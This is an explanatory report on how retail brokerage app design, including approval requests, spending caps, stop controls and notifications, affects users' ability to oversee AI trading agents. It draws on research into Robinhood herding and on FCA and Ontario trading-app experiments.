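# How interface design shapes retail users' oversight of AI financial agents

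## What retail users hand to an AI agent, and what overseeing it takes

An AI financial agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can place orders or make payments for a user as well as give information. During 2026, several brokers opened their accounts to such agents for retail users, meaning individuals who invest their own money. Robinhood (2026) reports that more than 150,000 of its customers had opened an account for an agent by late September. The US brokerage app has about 27.7 million customers, by The Information's count.

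The customer stays responsible for whatever the agent does, so they need to be able to oversee it. To do that, they must be able to see what the agent does, notice when it departs from their instructions or interests, and stop it in time to prevent or limit harm. App design affects all three through what the screen shows, when the agent pauses to ask the customer, how much money it can access, and how fast the stop button works.

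### One order, from sentence to execution

Robinhood's help page *Agentic Trading overview* gives customers a sample instruction to buy $100 of ROAR (a stand-in for a stock's ticker symbol) "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". This is a standing instruction, an order to the agent to act repeatedly, either on a schedule or whenever a condition holds. The instruction and any limits the user sets together form the agent's mandate. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an outside agent can use on the account, which makes it possible to trace the steps from the sample instruction to a trade.

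1. The user types the sentence to the agent. This is the cheapest place to intervene. The user can ask the agent to restate the plan, say how it will measure the fall, and accept a ceiling on total spending.
2. The agent asks the broker for a quote and receives the current price and the previous day's close. If ROAR closed at $50 and now trades at $49, the condition holds. The user could look here too, but only by having the agent's window open at that moment.
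3. The agent can send the broker a trial version of the order, which returns any pre-trade warnings. Those warnings go to the agent. The user reads them only if the agent passes them on or the chat window displays them.
4. If the user wants to confirm trades, the agent now shows an approval request, a prompt that asks the user to accept or reject one action before it happens. If the user has told the agent to act without asking, this step drops out.
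5. The agent places the order. The user or the agent can still cancel it while it is open, though an order to buy a heavily traded stock at the market price usually executes almost at once.
6. The trade appears in the account's activity list. The user can now sell the shares at whatever price the market offers, and can stop the agent from buying more.

The most likely mistake in this example happens at step 1 and becomes visible at step 6. "Every time" could mean once on each day that ROAR is down 2%, or at every check that finds it down 2%. Suppose the agent checks every fifteen minutes and the price stays low through a trading session of six and a half hours. The agent would spend $100 under the first reading, but under the second it would buy 26 times and spend $2,600. Each purchase would look like what the user asked for when viewed on its own. A hard limit, meaning a cap that the broker's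 system enforces and the agent cannot exceed, contains the damage even if nobody notices the mistake. With $500 in a separate account, the agent runs out of money after five purchases.

### Informing, proposing, trading alone

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines an agent by its capacity to start or materially shape a transaction under authority that someone else has delegated. By this definition, a chatbot in a brokerage app that explains a risk report is not an agent, however fluent it is, but a crude script that can move money may be.

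Interactive Brokers, a US-based international broker, has products on both sides of that boundary. In October 2025 it launched Ask IBKR, which answers questions about a customer's holdings, such as which sector the portfolio holds too little of relative to the S&P 500 (Interactive Brokers, 2025). Ask IBKR only informs, so a wrong answer costs the customer no money until they act on it.

In June 2026 Interactive Brokers connected its accounts to Claude under the slogan "The Client Approves Every Trade" (Interactive Brokers, 2026). According to the broker's guide, *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account*, the orders the AI proposes wait in a tab of the trading platform. The customer can edit or discard them there, and none goes from the tab to the market unless the customer submits it.

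Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, reported that from October 2026 connected AI platforms could submit orders without approval for each trade. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* sets out the conditions. The agent trades inside a separate "AI Partition" that the customer funds with cash, and it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. To qualify, a customer must first make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks in the mode that requires approval. These trades give the customer some familiarity with the agent, but it is less clear that they give practice in catching errors, since all the agent's proposals may be sound.

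A user may need to change only one setting to let an agent make trades on its own instead of just proposing them. By default, Robinhood's in-app agents need the user's approval for each trade, but the user can turn off that requirement at any time.

### Before, during and after

A user can oversee an agent before it acts, during each action, or afterwards, and brokers differ in which stage they emphasize.

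Before the agent acts, the user writes the mandate and sets the hard limits. Some apps add plan approval, in which the user reviews a whole strategy or sequence of actions once, before the agent carries out any of it. Public, another US brokerage, relies heavily on this. Its agent asks clarifying questions, shows the plan in plain English and then a final preview of the workflow, and waits for the user to press a button marked "Create & Activate", according to the setup page of Public's *Agents*. After that it runs whether or not the app is open. According to the introductory page of Public's *Agents*, an approved plan runs the same way every time, although the conversation that produces it can vary. Any mistake the language model made in interpreting the request is therefore already in the plan when the user reviews it, which makes that one review unusually valuable. But the user can't review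 future events, so someone who approves the ROAR plan also approves buying on a day when the company admits to fraud.

Approval requests come during the action, and their main strength is that the order waits for the user. But they add friction, a step or delay that makes an action slower. Friction can help the user think or merely get in the way, as a request at three in the morning does. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts. Researchers have measured this fatigue in users of a coding agent.

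Afterwards the user has notifications, an activity feed and some kind of stop button. Public notifies the user of every transaction, movement of money and error, and says it keeps a running log of everything the agent evaluates and acts on. The user has to set up notifications for when the agent runs or skips a run. This matters for an agent meant to sell when a price falls, because the costly failure may be an order it never places, and the standard notifications cover things that happened.

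Stop buttons differ in what they stop. Pausing an agent at Public takes effect instantly. At Interactive Brokers, revoking the AI's access does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders, so a customer who revokes access in a falling market still has to deal with those orders. Neither control reverses a finished trade. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may "move quickly" and may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Interactive Brokers says its connection slows the agent's orders, which is useful because it gives the user more time to act.

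### A three-factor model

A small piece of arithmetic helps to compare these designs. It is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers, and no study has estimated it for trading agents. Call an order harmful if it departs from the user's mandate or interests. Then

share of harmful orders stopped = L × R × T

where L is the share of harmful orders the user looks at, R is the share of those that the user recognises as harmful, and T is the share of the recognised ones that the user stops in time. The equation is true by definition. Its use is that it forces one to ask about each factor separately.

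| Situation | Looks at (L) | Recognises (R) | Stops in time (T) | Harmful orders stopped, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, skilled user with time to act | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73 |
| Same user, unfamiliar kind of trade | 90% | 20% | 90% | 16 |
| Approval request for every order, hurried user | 100% | 15% | 100% | 15 |
| Expert who hears of each trade only after execution | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4 |

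The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so in the second row, perfect attention and a perfect stop button would raise the result only from 16 to 20. An app that asks about every order maximizes L and T but can still stop very little.

Changing one factor can also change another. Suppose every order waits for the user's decision, and the user carefully examines half of them and recognises 60% of the harmful ones in that half. The user then stops 30 of every 100 harmful orders. If the app starts requiring an answer on every order, the user may look at all of them but skim. If recognition drops to 25% as a result, the user stops only 25 in 100. These numbers are invented, so they can't show whether requiring an answer helps or hurts. That depends on how far recognition actually drops, which has to be measured.

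Standing instructions make T more complicated, in a way that helps the user. A notification comes too late to stop the purchase it reports, but a user who reads one after the third of those 26 ROAR purchases and pauses the agent prevents the other 23.

The model counts orders rather than dollars, so a ruinous trade counts the same as a trivial one. It also leaves out the good orders that a nervous user blocks, and most of the effect of hard limits, which cap the loss even when the user doesn't stop any orders.

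### Why retail users are a hard case

People delegate tasks when they lack the time or knowledge to do them, and the same lack makes it hard to check the delegate's work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. For a retail user, it affects every factor in oversight. Someone without time looks at fewer orders, someone without skill recognises fewer of the bad ones, and someone asleep stops none. Brokers court these users. In its September announcement, Robinhood pitches its in-app agents to anyone "regardless of their familiarity with AI" and describes an upcoming feature that looks for opportunities overnight.

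Users can check whether an order followed the mandate much more easily than whether it served their interests. They can see whether the agent bought $100 of ROAR or $2,600, but even afterwards, the trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible or reckless. Researchers partly get around this by measuring abnormal returns (a security's return minus the return expected from the market or a comparable benchmark) over many trades, which a user looking at one notification can't do.

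Retail users also cannot safely assume that an agent makes better investment decisions than they would. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed public research up to the end of August 2026 and found no general AI method that earned lasting excess returns after costs. They cite a study by Carlin and colleagues in which AI-managed household portfolios could end up concentrated without earning statistically significant abnormal returns. They add that a platform's order connection demonstrates connectivity, "not safe operation or investment skill". Their review does not rule out that some private system makes money, but it means that retail users have no good public grounds for skipping the checks.

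A professional firm that runs a trading algorithm usually has its own risk controls around it, as Gong points out. The retail user often has only the broker's caps and their own attention. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* tells customers that the company does not control, supervise or monitor outside agents, and that they assume all risk for the orders. The possible loss, as Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) noted at the launch, extends to the entire investment. (What the law requires of the broker is a separate matter from what its disclaimers say.)

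The broker's income may rise with the number of trades. Some brokers charge customers a commission, which is a fee on each order, and Interactive Brokers' standard trading charges can apply to orders from an AI too. Brokers that charge no commission on stocks, such as Robinhood, can earn through payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays the broker for sending it customers' orders and profits from the small gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. Subscriptions, by contrast, bring in the same monthly fee however much the customer trades. Robinhood's paid membership had 5 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

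Robinhood still earns most of its revenue from trading. Transactions brought in $867 million of its $1.424 billion in revenue that quarter, or 61%, with options alone accounting for $399 million, according to 钛媒体's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026). When a broker earns money from transactions, an agent that buys ROAR 26 times gives it 26 chances to earn, even if the user may have wanted only one purchase.

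That incentive does not show that any broker designs its agent to overtrade. Brokers also have a reason to protect customers, because those who lose everything stop trading. Still, Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025) reported that Public expected its AI features to bring more users and more trades, and that almost half of the conversations with its earlier research assistant led to a transaction within 24 hours. Some of those customers had presumably decided to trade before they asked, so the figure does not measure how many trades the assistant caused.

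Well before agents arrived, brokers shaped what their customers traded and how often. They did so through digital engagement practices, which are design features meant to draw investors into using an app, such as push notifications, points or leaderboards. A feature that shows the same few stocks to millions of people can also encourage herding, in which many investors buy or sell the same security at the same time.

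## Stock lists and herding among Robinhood users, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, Robinhood's app showed millions of people the same short list of the day's biggest price moves. Robinhood also published how many users held each stock, which let outsiders study what people bought. Users placed every order themselves, without AI agents. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the stocks these users crowded into each day earned abnormal returns averaging -4.7% over the next 20 trading days. They attribute the crowding partly to the app's design and say it also fits an inexperienced user base.

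### What the holder counts show

The website Robintrack copied Robinhood's counts of how many users held each stock about once an hour from May 2018 until August 2020, when Robinhood stopped publishing them. On the afternoon of August 3, 2020, for instance, 645,535 users held Apple. The counts don't show how many shares each user owned, what they paid, or who they were.

The paper's working version, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021), uses the counts to identify herding. For each day, it takes every stock that had at least 100 holders the day before and had gained holders since, and ranks these stocks by the new count divided by the old one. The top 0.5% are that day's herding episodes, about nine a day and 4,884 in all. In the median episode, the number of holders rose by 56%, the equivalent of going from 500 holders to 780 in a day. Because the measure is relative, it mostly catches stocks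 that few people held; 20,000 new Apple holders would have been a rise of only about 3%.

On the day of a herding episode, the stock's price rose by 14% on average, mostly at the market's opening, although roughly a third of the stocks fell sharply. The stock's abnormal return from that day's close averaged -3.5% after five days and -4.7% after 20. Someone who put $1,000 into such a stock at the close would, on average, have been about $47 behind someone who held the whole market after those 20 days.

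Average losses were larger when crowding was heavier. In more than 20,000 episodes, the number of users holding a stock grew by at least 10% in a day, and the average 20-day loss was 1.8%. In the 45 episodes with growth of at least 750%, the average loss was 19.6%.

The five-day loss stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% in regressions that added controls for recent returns and for buying by retail investors generally. These controls matter because a stock that has just jumped often falls back regardless of who bought it, so some of the loss could be unrelated to Robinhood. Losses also followed episodes in which the price had dropped overnight, which a fall after a jump can't explain. Companies worth more than $1 billion showed no such pattern. These results are what one would expect if the buying itself pushed prices too high, since a few thousand small purchases can move a small company's share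 price but hardly Apple's.

Robinhood users as a group lost about 5.5% per herding episode relative to putting the same money into an S&P 500 fund at the same times. Barber and colleagues calculated this by comparing average purchase and sale prices from ten days before each episode to 20 days after it. Any gains by early buyers were therefore too small to offset the losses of latecomers.

### Separating the app from its users

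Half of Robinhood's users were first-time investors, and earlier research had found that inexperienced investors are especially likely to buy stocks that catch their attention. Herding on Robinhood could therefore reflect who joined rather than what the app showed them. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying by Robinhood users and 24% of net buying by retail investors in general, but either explanation would produce that difference.

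Robinhood's trading system failed three times in 2020. During each outage, Robinhood users couldn't trade but customers of other brokers could, so the drop in retail trading shows which stocks Robinhood users would have been trading. Researchers looked separately at the 50 stocks most held on Robinhood and at 50 "high-attention" stocks, which they identified by signs such as extreme returns, unusual volume, news coverage and Google searches.

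| Outage in 2020 | All stocks | 50 most popular on Robinhood | 50 high-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, all day | -0.7 | -5.2 | -4.9 |
| March 3, late morning | -1.7 | -6.6 | -5.1 |
| June 18, around midday | -0.7 | -3.0 | -0.8 |

*Change in retail investors' share of all trades, in percentage points, from Barber and colleagues.*

On March 2 the drop in high-attention stocks was 28% of their usual retail share, against 6% for stocks overall. In June, though, high-attention stocks fell barely more than the rest, so this evidence comes mostly from two consecutive days in early March. (Heavy trading might itself have broken the system, but March 2 ranked only 12th by volume among the 21 days around it.)

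An outage stops Robinhood's users from trading and removes the app's display at the same time. Trading data from outages can therefore show that Robinhood users favoured attention-grabbing stocks more than other retail investors did, but not whether the difference came from the users or the app's design.

To find the reason, Barber and colleagues used two peculiarities of Robinhood's "Top Mover" list. One was that it ranked gainers and losers together. It showed the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most since the previous close, in either direction, so a stock down 30% appeared above one up 25%. Sites such as Yahoo Finance list gainers and losers separately and usually display gainers more prominently. If lists direct attention, Robinhood users should buy big losers about as readily as big gainers, while other investors should prefer gainers.

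The data fit that prediction. At the same rank in the list of overnight moves, retail investors in general made at least 133 fewer net purchases of a loser than of a gainer, about the same difference as a change of ten places in the ranking. Robinhood users bought slightly more of the losers. The general figures include trades by Robinhood users, which if anything makes the contrast look smaller.

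But this could also have happened without the list, if Robinhood attracted an even mix of people who chase rising stocks and people who look for bargains among falling ones.

The list's size cutoff helps to rule out the explanation that a mix of trend-chasers and bargain hunters drove the buying. Robinhood listed only companies worth more than $300 million, so a company worth $305 million that moved 9% overnight could make the list, while one worth $295 million with the same move could not. Trend-chasers and bargain hunters would have no obvious reason to treat the two differently. The paper compares top movers worth $300 million to $350 million with similar movers worth $250 million to $300 million, while allowing for a gradual effect of company size. Crossing the cutoff brought between 96 and 247 extra Robinhood holders during the day, depending on how that gradual effect was modelled.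 The same test at $250 million, where the list had no cutoff, showed no significant jump.

This is good evidence that the screen changed what people bought, though it has gaps. Nine of the 12 versions of the test, which used different ranges of company size and different fitted curves, gave results significant at the 5% level. The list also had to be reconstructed from price data, because no record of what the app displayed was available. The median herding episode added about 290 holders, so an effect of 100 to 250 holders is large enough to matter. But a test on companies near $300 million in market value can't show what share of all herding the list caused.

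Some of the herding surely came from sources other than the app's stock lists. Many users swapped tips on forums such as Reddit's WallStreetBets. When Barber and colleagues looked for herding in retail trades across all brokers, 73% of the episodes they found were the same as those on Robinhood. The app's simplicity may also have contributed. Robinhood offered five charting indicators, while its rival TD Ameritrade offered 489, and Barber and colleagues suggest that people with fewer things to look at are more likely to react to the same thing at once. Their tests don't isolate the effect of the app's notifications or game-like features.

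### How the crowd could do well while its herds lost money

This evidence does not show that Robinhood users did badly overall. In *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, Welch (2022) built a portfolio reflecting the whole crowd's holdings from mid-2018 to mid-2020 and found that it had good timing and good alpha, meaning a return above what standard models predict for the risks taken. Users added to their holdings when the market crashed in March 2020 and gained from the recovery. Barber and colleagues are more cautious but don't contradict him on this point. They estimated that users' aggregate performance was not reliably different from zero.

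The two findings can both hold because they concern different sets of stocks. Welch tracks everything users held, which leaned towards heavily traded stocks, most of them big. Barber and colleagues track about nine stocks a day out of roughly 7,200, starting just after users rushed in. As a hypothetical example, suppose 98% of users' money beats the market by 0.5% in a month, and the other 2% is in stocks they have just rushed into, which trail the market by 4.7%. The whole portfolio still beats the market by about 0.4%.

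The holder counts also combine users who trade very differently. A user who bought Apple and held it is averaged with one who bought a new Top Mover every week, so the second may have done badly even though users did well overall. Similarly, a gain in an account's total for the year can hide repeated losses on one kind of purchase. The same is true when an agent makes the purchases, although neither study looked at individual accounts or at agents.

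### Trading often, and trading by phone

Apps can also make it easier to trade often, which older evidence links to lower returns. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, compared with 16.4% for the average household and 17.9% for the market. The average household replaced three quarters of its portfolio each year.

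Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders did about equally well, so active households earned less mainly because they paid more to trade. Yosef Bonaparte and Russell Cooper estimated those costs from the same records, in a 2010 paper attached to a letter that Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2023) sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A purchase carried a fixed cost of about $56 and a sale about $61, plus a small percentage and the gap between buying and selling prices. By these estimates, buying and later selling $12,500 of stock, about the average trade, would cost roughly $274, or 2.2%. Replacing three quarters of a portfolio each year would therefore cost about 1.6% a year, close to the 1.5-point gap between the average household and the market. The two figures are close partly by chance, because these households also held a different mix of stocks from the market's.

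Bonaparte and colleagues wrote to warn the regulator against relying on the 2000 study. They object that it covers one broker in the 1990s, before commission-free trading, and that households may trade for sensible reasons, such as managing risk or funding their spending. Their model reproduces high turnover and low net returns without assuming that anyone is overconfident. But the 2010 paper attached to their letter had concluded that neither rational trading nor overconfidence could match the facts, so the explanation depends heavily on how one builds the model.

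An agent that trades ten times a day at a commission-free broker doesn't run up the fees it would have in 1995, though it still pays the gap between buying and selling prices. But users' losses in Robinhood's herding episodes came from the prices at which they bought, not from commissions.

The device someone trades on also seems to matter. *Smart(Phone) Investing* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) studied more than 18,000 customers of two German banks who had used the banks' trading apps at some point between 2010 and 2017. People who trade by phone differ from those who don't, so the paper compared trades that the same person made in the same month by phone and by other means. This rules out differences between people, and changes in a person from one month to the next, as explanations for any gap between phone trades and other trades.

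When trading by phone, the same investor was 5.6 percentage points more likely to buy a "lottery-type" asset (a cheap, volatile one with a small chance of a large gain), compared with a usual rate of 12% among these customers. They were also 8.7 points more likely to buy one of the past year's big winners and 6.6 points more likely to buy one of its big losers. Over 12 months, their phone purchases had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) 0.14 lower than their other purchases, against an average of 0.39. These were experienced customers who had been with their bank for almost nine years on average.

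Kalda and colleagues found no sign that people's trades on other devices became safer once they had the app, as they should have if people were simply saving their riskier trades for the phone. In some comparisons, the other trades became slightly riskier too. The size of the phone effect is less certain than its direction. At the one bank that recorded trading hours, comparing trades made at the same time of day reduced the lottery effect to 2.1 points.

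The banks' apps also prominently displayed stocks with large recent gains or losses, so lists like Robinhood's could have caused the phone effect. Kalda and colleagues tested this by excluding purchases of each day's 100 best and 100 worst performers, and then by examining only mutual funds, which the apps did not feature in the same way. The phone effect remained in both tests. This is compatible with the Top Mover result, which shows that a list can affect purchases at Robinhood. The German data suggest that removing such lists would leave much of the difference between phone and other trades. The researchers could not see how the apps had looked at launch, so they could not test every feature of the screen.

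Across most of the study's measures, the phone effect was about two and a half times as large between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. as during market hours, which is the study's best clue to the mechanism. The effect was weaker between 8 and 9 a.m., when the exchanges were also closed, so closed exchanges don't explain the evening increase. The study's proposed explanation is that people rely more on quick, intuitive judgment when they are tired or relaxing. If this is right, an approval request answered on a phone in the evening may get less thought than the same request answered at a desk in the morning. This is an inference from people who were choosing their own trades, and reviewing an agent's proposal may work differently.

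Checking investments more often does not guarantee better judgment. *Smartphone Trading Technology, Investor Behavior, and Mutual Fund Performance*, a study of a large investment adviser's new phone app, found that customers who adopted it paid more attention to their investments and traded more. They also moved their money more in response to funds' short-term returns.

### What choosing every order does for oversight

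A human decided on every purchase in the Robinhood data, which is the feature people tend to find most reassuring in an AI agent's trades. Users saw each order before it went out and could have dropped it. In the three-factor model, the rates of looking and of stopping in time were close to 100%, so the outcome depended on whether users recognised a poor purchase.

A user who saw a company on the list could examine it carefully, but nothing on that screen prompted them to compare it with a nearly identical company that fell just short of the $300 million cutoff. The study shows that users controlled their orders after the app's sorting rule had already narrowed thousands of stocks to 20. It can't show that they were careless, because no one measured how long they thought before they bought.

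An agent that proposes trades also narrows the field, often to a single stock. By inference from the Robinhood case, a user who approves each proposal will tend to check whether that order looks reasonable, and will seldom ask which others the agent passed over. The parallel is imperfect, because an agent can explain its choice and answer questions, and it can work from a mandate that the user wrote. It might also search far more widely than a person with a phone would. (If many agents share a model, they could also steer their users towards the same stocks.)

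Telling users how the selection works may not be enough. Robinhood's web disclosures stated the $300 million rule, yet users' purchases still reflected it. Barber and colleagues conclude that "disclosure alone is not sufficient to assure good investor outcomes", because the way a screen displays information can help or hurt investors.

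## The UK regulator's trading app experiment and account records

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, directly tested notifications and game-like features, for which Robinhood offered no natural experiment like the size cutoff on its stock list. FCA researchers built a mock trading app and randomly assigned the features each person saw. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 9,140 people. Push notifications and a points scheme each made people trade more. All four features tested drew people away from a paid task, and none measurably increased how often people looked at risk information.

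Participants placed every trade themselves, so what follows bears on AI agents only by inference.

### A market where trading did not pay

The participants came from an online panel, and about half already used trading apps. Each received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, to divide among six companies and three funds. Three of these nine investments were low risk, three medium and three high. The high-risk prices swung about as much as a well-known cryptocurrency's. Participants could click an icon to see an investment's risk score and past performance. They paid no fee on these first purchases.

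Prices then moved for five minutes. Each minute stood for a year, and every investment had an expected return of 4% a minute, or about 22% over the session. Participants could keep trading, but each trade now cost 2% of its value. They could also switch to another screen and earn a penny for each short string of letters and numbers they copied out, while prices kept moving.

Participants could not expect to gain by trading, because the risky companies had the same expected return as the safe funds and past prices did not help predict future ones. Switching between investments meant paying the 2% fee twice, so moving 1,000 experimental pounds from a fund to a company cost about 40 pounds, which is what the money could be expected to earn in a minute. The best plan was to invest everything at the start, at whatever level of risk felt comfortable, and then concentrate on the typing. The researchers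 did not tell participants that expected returns were equal, but they announced the fee before anyone could incur it.

Even the control group, whose app had none of the four features, made 13.6 trades on average, though buying every investment once would take only nine. About 8% of all participants had sold everything by the end, although the market was growing at 4% a minute.

Extra trades in the experiment were almost always errors, whereas in a real account they might be sensible responses to news or a need for cash. This makes the trade counts unusually easy to interpret, but it also means the experiment can't show whether a feature helps people act when they should, such as when they need to stop an agent.

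### What the four features changed

Each of the other four groups had one extra feature:

- **Flashing prices** flickered green or red with an arrow when they rose or fell.
- **Push notifications** appeared every 15 seconds, on both the trading and the typing screens, with messages such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!"
- **A leaderboard** listed the best traders from an earlier pilot and showed participants how they compared.
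- **Points and a prize draw** gave participants a 70% chance of 1,000 points for each purchase after the first round. More points meant a better chance of winning £10.

The experiment had about 10,000 participants, so the draw was worth an average of a tenth of a penny to each. Entering one correct string on the typing screen paid ten times as much.

| Feature | Trades | Strings typed | Times risk information opened |
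|---|---|---|---|
| Control group average | 13.6 | 15.1 | 12.3 |
| Flashing prices | 0.0 | -1.1* | -1.1* |
| Push notifications | +1.5* | -3.8* | -0.3 |
| Leaderboard | +0.6 | -2.2* | +0.2 |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6* | -3.1* | +0.8 |

*Differences from the control group, from Gathergood and colleagues (2024). An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The threshold for trades was stricter than for the other two columns.*

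Push notifications raised the number of trades by 11%, and points raised it by 12%. Flashing prices made no difference. The leaderboard's effect on the number of trades was too small to distinguish from chance, although people who saw it bought 6% more shares.

The features had less effect on risk. In every group, people ended up with around 30% of their holdings in the riskiest investments. But notifications increased the share of trades in those investments by 3.5 percentage points, from 36%, and the points scheme increased it by 2 percentage points. The notifications mentioned only medium- and high-risk companies, which may explain their effect. The effect of the points scheme is harder to explain, because the scheme favoured no particular investment.

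Returns did not differ reliably between the groups, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower, so 1.5 extra trades would correspond to a return about 0.16 points lower. Luck made individual returns vary so much that the estimate for notifications had a margin of error of almost two points either way.

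The features cost participants far more in lost typing earnings than in extra trading. People who got notifications typed 3.8 fewer strings and so earned 3.8p less, whereas their extra trades would have cost them less than a tenth of a penny.

The features affected some groups more than others. Participants answered three standard questions about interest, inflation and diversification, and 13% got no more than one right. Converted to percentages, the study's estimates imply that the leaderboard increased trading by about 28% in this group and by about 1% among everyone else. Flashing prices increased trading by 16% in the low-scoring group and reduced it by 2% among everyone else. Notifications and points raised women's trading by 17% to 18% and men's by about 5%. Among people aged 18 to 34, every feature except flashing prices led to riskier final portfolios, an effect that did not appear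 in the sample as a whole.

These subgroup results are less reliable than the main ones. Gathergood and colleagues tested four features under six ways of dividing the sample, which makes 24 comparisons for trading frequency alone. They found five significant results at the usual 5% level, where chance would produce about one. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but it is hard to know which. The group with low financial literacy also had only about 240 people for each version of the app.

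### More time on the app, no more attention to risk

Every feature reduced how much people typed, by between 8% and 25%, and the researchers infer that people spent the time on the trading app instead. No feature measurably increased how often people opened the risk information, which suggests that they did not use the extra time to study the investments. With flashing prices, the average number of openings fell from 12.3 to 11.2.

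The researchers did not measure time on the app directly. Notifications also appeared on the typing screen, so they may have slowed people down by interrupting them rather than by drawing them to the app. That doesn't explain the results for flashing prices or the leaderboard, which appeared only on the trading screen.

The drop in openings under flashing prices is also uncertain. It was a secondary result and would have failed the stricter threshold that the researchers used for the number of trades. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about two openings per person. Someone who had already read all nine risk scores had little reason to open them again, so a flat count of openings does not prove that people were careless.

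Even with those doubts, the experiment separates looking from recognising, the first two factors in the three-factor model. The features got people to look at the app, and two of them got people to trade, but none got people to consult the information that might have helped them judge a trade. This suggests that a broker that counts how many customers open the app after an alert about an agent's trade learns something about whether they look, but almost nothing about whether they would recognise a bad trade.

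The comparison is limited because the FCA designed its notifications to contain no useful information, whereas an alert about an agent's trade can tell the user what they need to know, such as the amount spent and the limit they had set. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that apps could use the same attention-grabbing features to direct people to information on fees and risk, but they didn't test this.

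More attention could also harm users. The participants' best response to a falling price was to leave their investments alone, and the same may be true for someone whose agent is following a sound long-term plan. Overriding the agent because of a flashing red number would then be poor oversight, even though the user exercised control.

### Why points worked better in Ontario

Points increased trading by 39% in a Canadian experiment, more than three times their effect in the FCA's experiment. The Behavioural Insights Team ran the Canadian experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). The 2,430 participants invested $10,000 of pretend money in six made-up stocks over seven simulated weeks. They earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more, depending on their final balance. One group also received 100 points for every purchase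 or sale. 1,200 points were worth one cent, so even someone who traded every stock every week would have made only about eight cents from them. This group made 25.5 trades on average, compared with 18.4 in the control group. The 39% figure is adjusted for differences between the participants.

Gathergood and colleagues suggest that fees may explain the gap, since trading in the Ontario simulation was free. Participants there who couldn't predict prices lost nothing on average by making another trade, so collecting points left them slightly better off. In the FCA's experiment, another trade incurred a fee and took time away from a task that paid better. The FCA's 12% effect, though smaller, is therefore better evidence than Ontario's 39% that points can lead people to act against their own interests.

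The experiments differed in other ways too. Ontario's participants got points for every trade, sales as well as purchases, while the FCA's got a 70% chance of points that only improved their odds in a draw. The Ontario simulation also paused each week to offer a chance to trade, which may itself have encouraged trading, and it had no side task to compete for attention. No one has varied these details one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. To its customers, a broker that charges no commission looks more like the Ontario simulation.

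A third group in Ontario saw a list that labelled three of the six stocks as the most actively traded that week. These participants traded about as often as the control group, but the listed stocks made up 50% of their trading by value, compared with 44% in the control group. Points, by contrast, changed how often people traded but not which stocks they chose. The list result is consistent with evidence from Robinhood's Top Mover list, though an effect measured in a market of only six stocks is weak evidence of how large it would be in a real app. Neither the list nor the points affected final balances, which is unsurprising when trading is free and lasts a single session.

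### Notifications sent to real investors

Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages’ Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, studied alerts that Robinhood sent to its customers between 2017 and 2020. By default, the app notified them when a stock they held or watched had risen or fallen 5% since the previous day's close. A price move that large attracts traders anyway, so a simple comparison of trading before and after would confuse the effect of the alert with the effect of the news. Moss therefore looked at fifteen-minute windows on either side of the 5% mark. Professional traders see the same news but don't get Robinhood's alerts, so Moss used changes in non-retail trading to estimate the effect of the news alone.

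Retail trades rose by at least 25% in the fifteen minutes after an alert. Stocks that had gone up had about eight more trades than the usual 29. Moss repeated the analysis at a 4% price move, which triggered no alert, and during Robinhood outages. Both checks supported the conclusion that the alerts caused the increase.

Most of the additional trades went against the price move. Sales made up 75% of the increase after a rise, and purchases made up 83% of it after a fall. Customers therefore seem to have responded to the price information in the alert, as well as to the reminder that they owned the stock. Overall, Moss found no meaningful change in how well retail investors' trades predicted the next week's returns, so the alerts apparently did not make these trades better or worse informed.

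Moss's 25% and the FCA's 11% measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. The FCA's figure covers all of a person's trading in a session with around 20 notifications, while Moss's covers trading in one stock for 15 minutes. If the increase had ended after those 15 minutes, and people had otherwise traded at the same pace all day, those eight extra trades would have added only about 1% to the day's retail trading in that stock.

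However, the 25% figure understates how strongly Robinhood's customers reacted. Moss could identify retail trades in public market data but could not tell which broker they came from, so the usual 29 trades include many by people who never received the alert.

Only about 1% of the Robinhood customers who held a stock traded it within an hour of the alert. The rest may have read the alert and sensibly done nothing, since a 5% move is seldom a reason to act. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt that notifications would get a malfunctioning agent stopped quickly. People might be far more likely to respond to an alert about a trade they never wanted, but Moss's data can't show whether they would.

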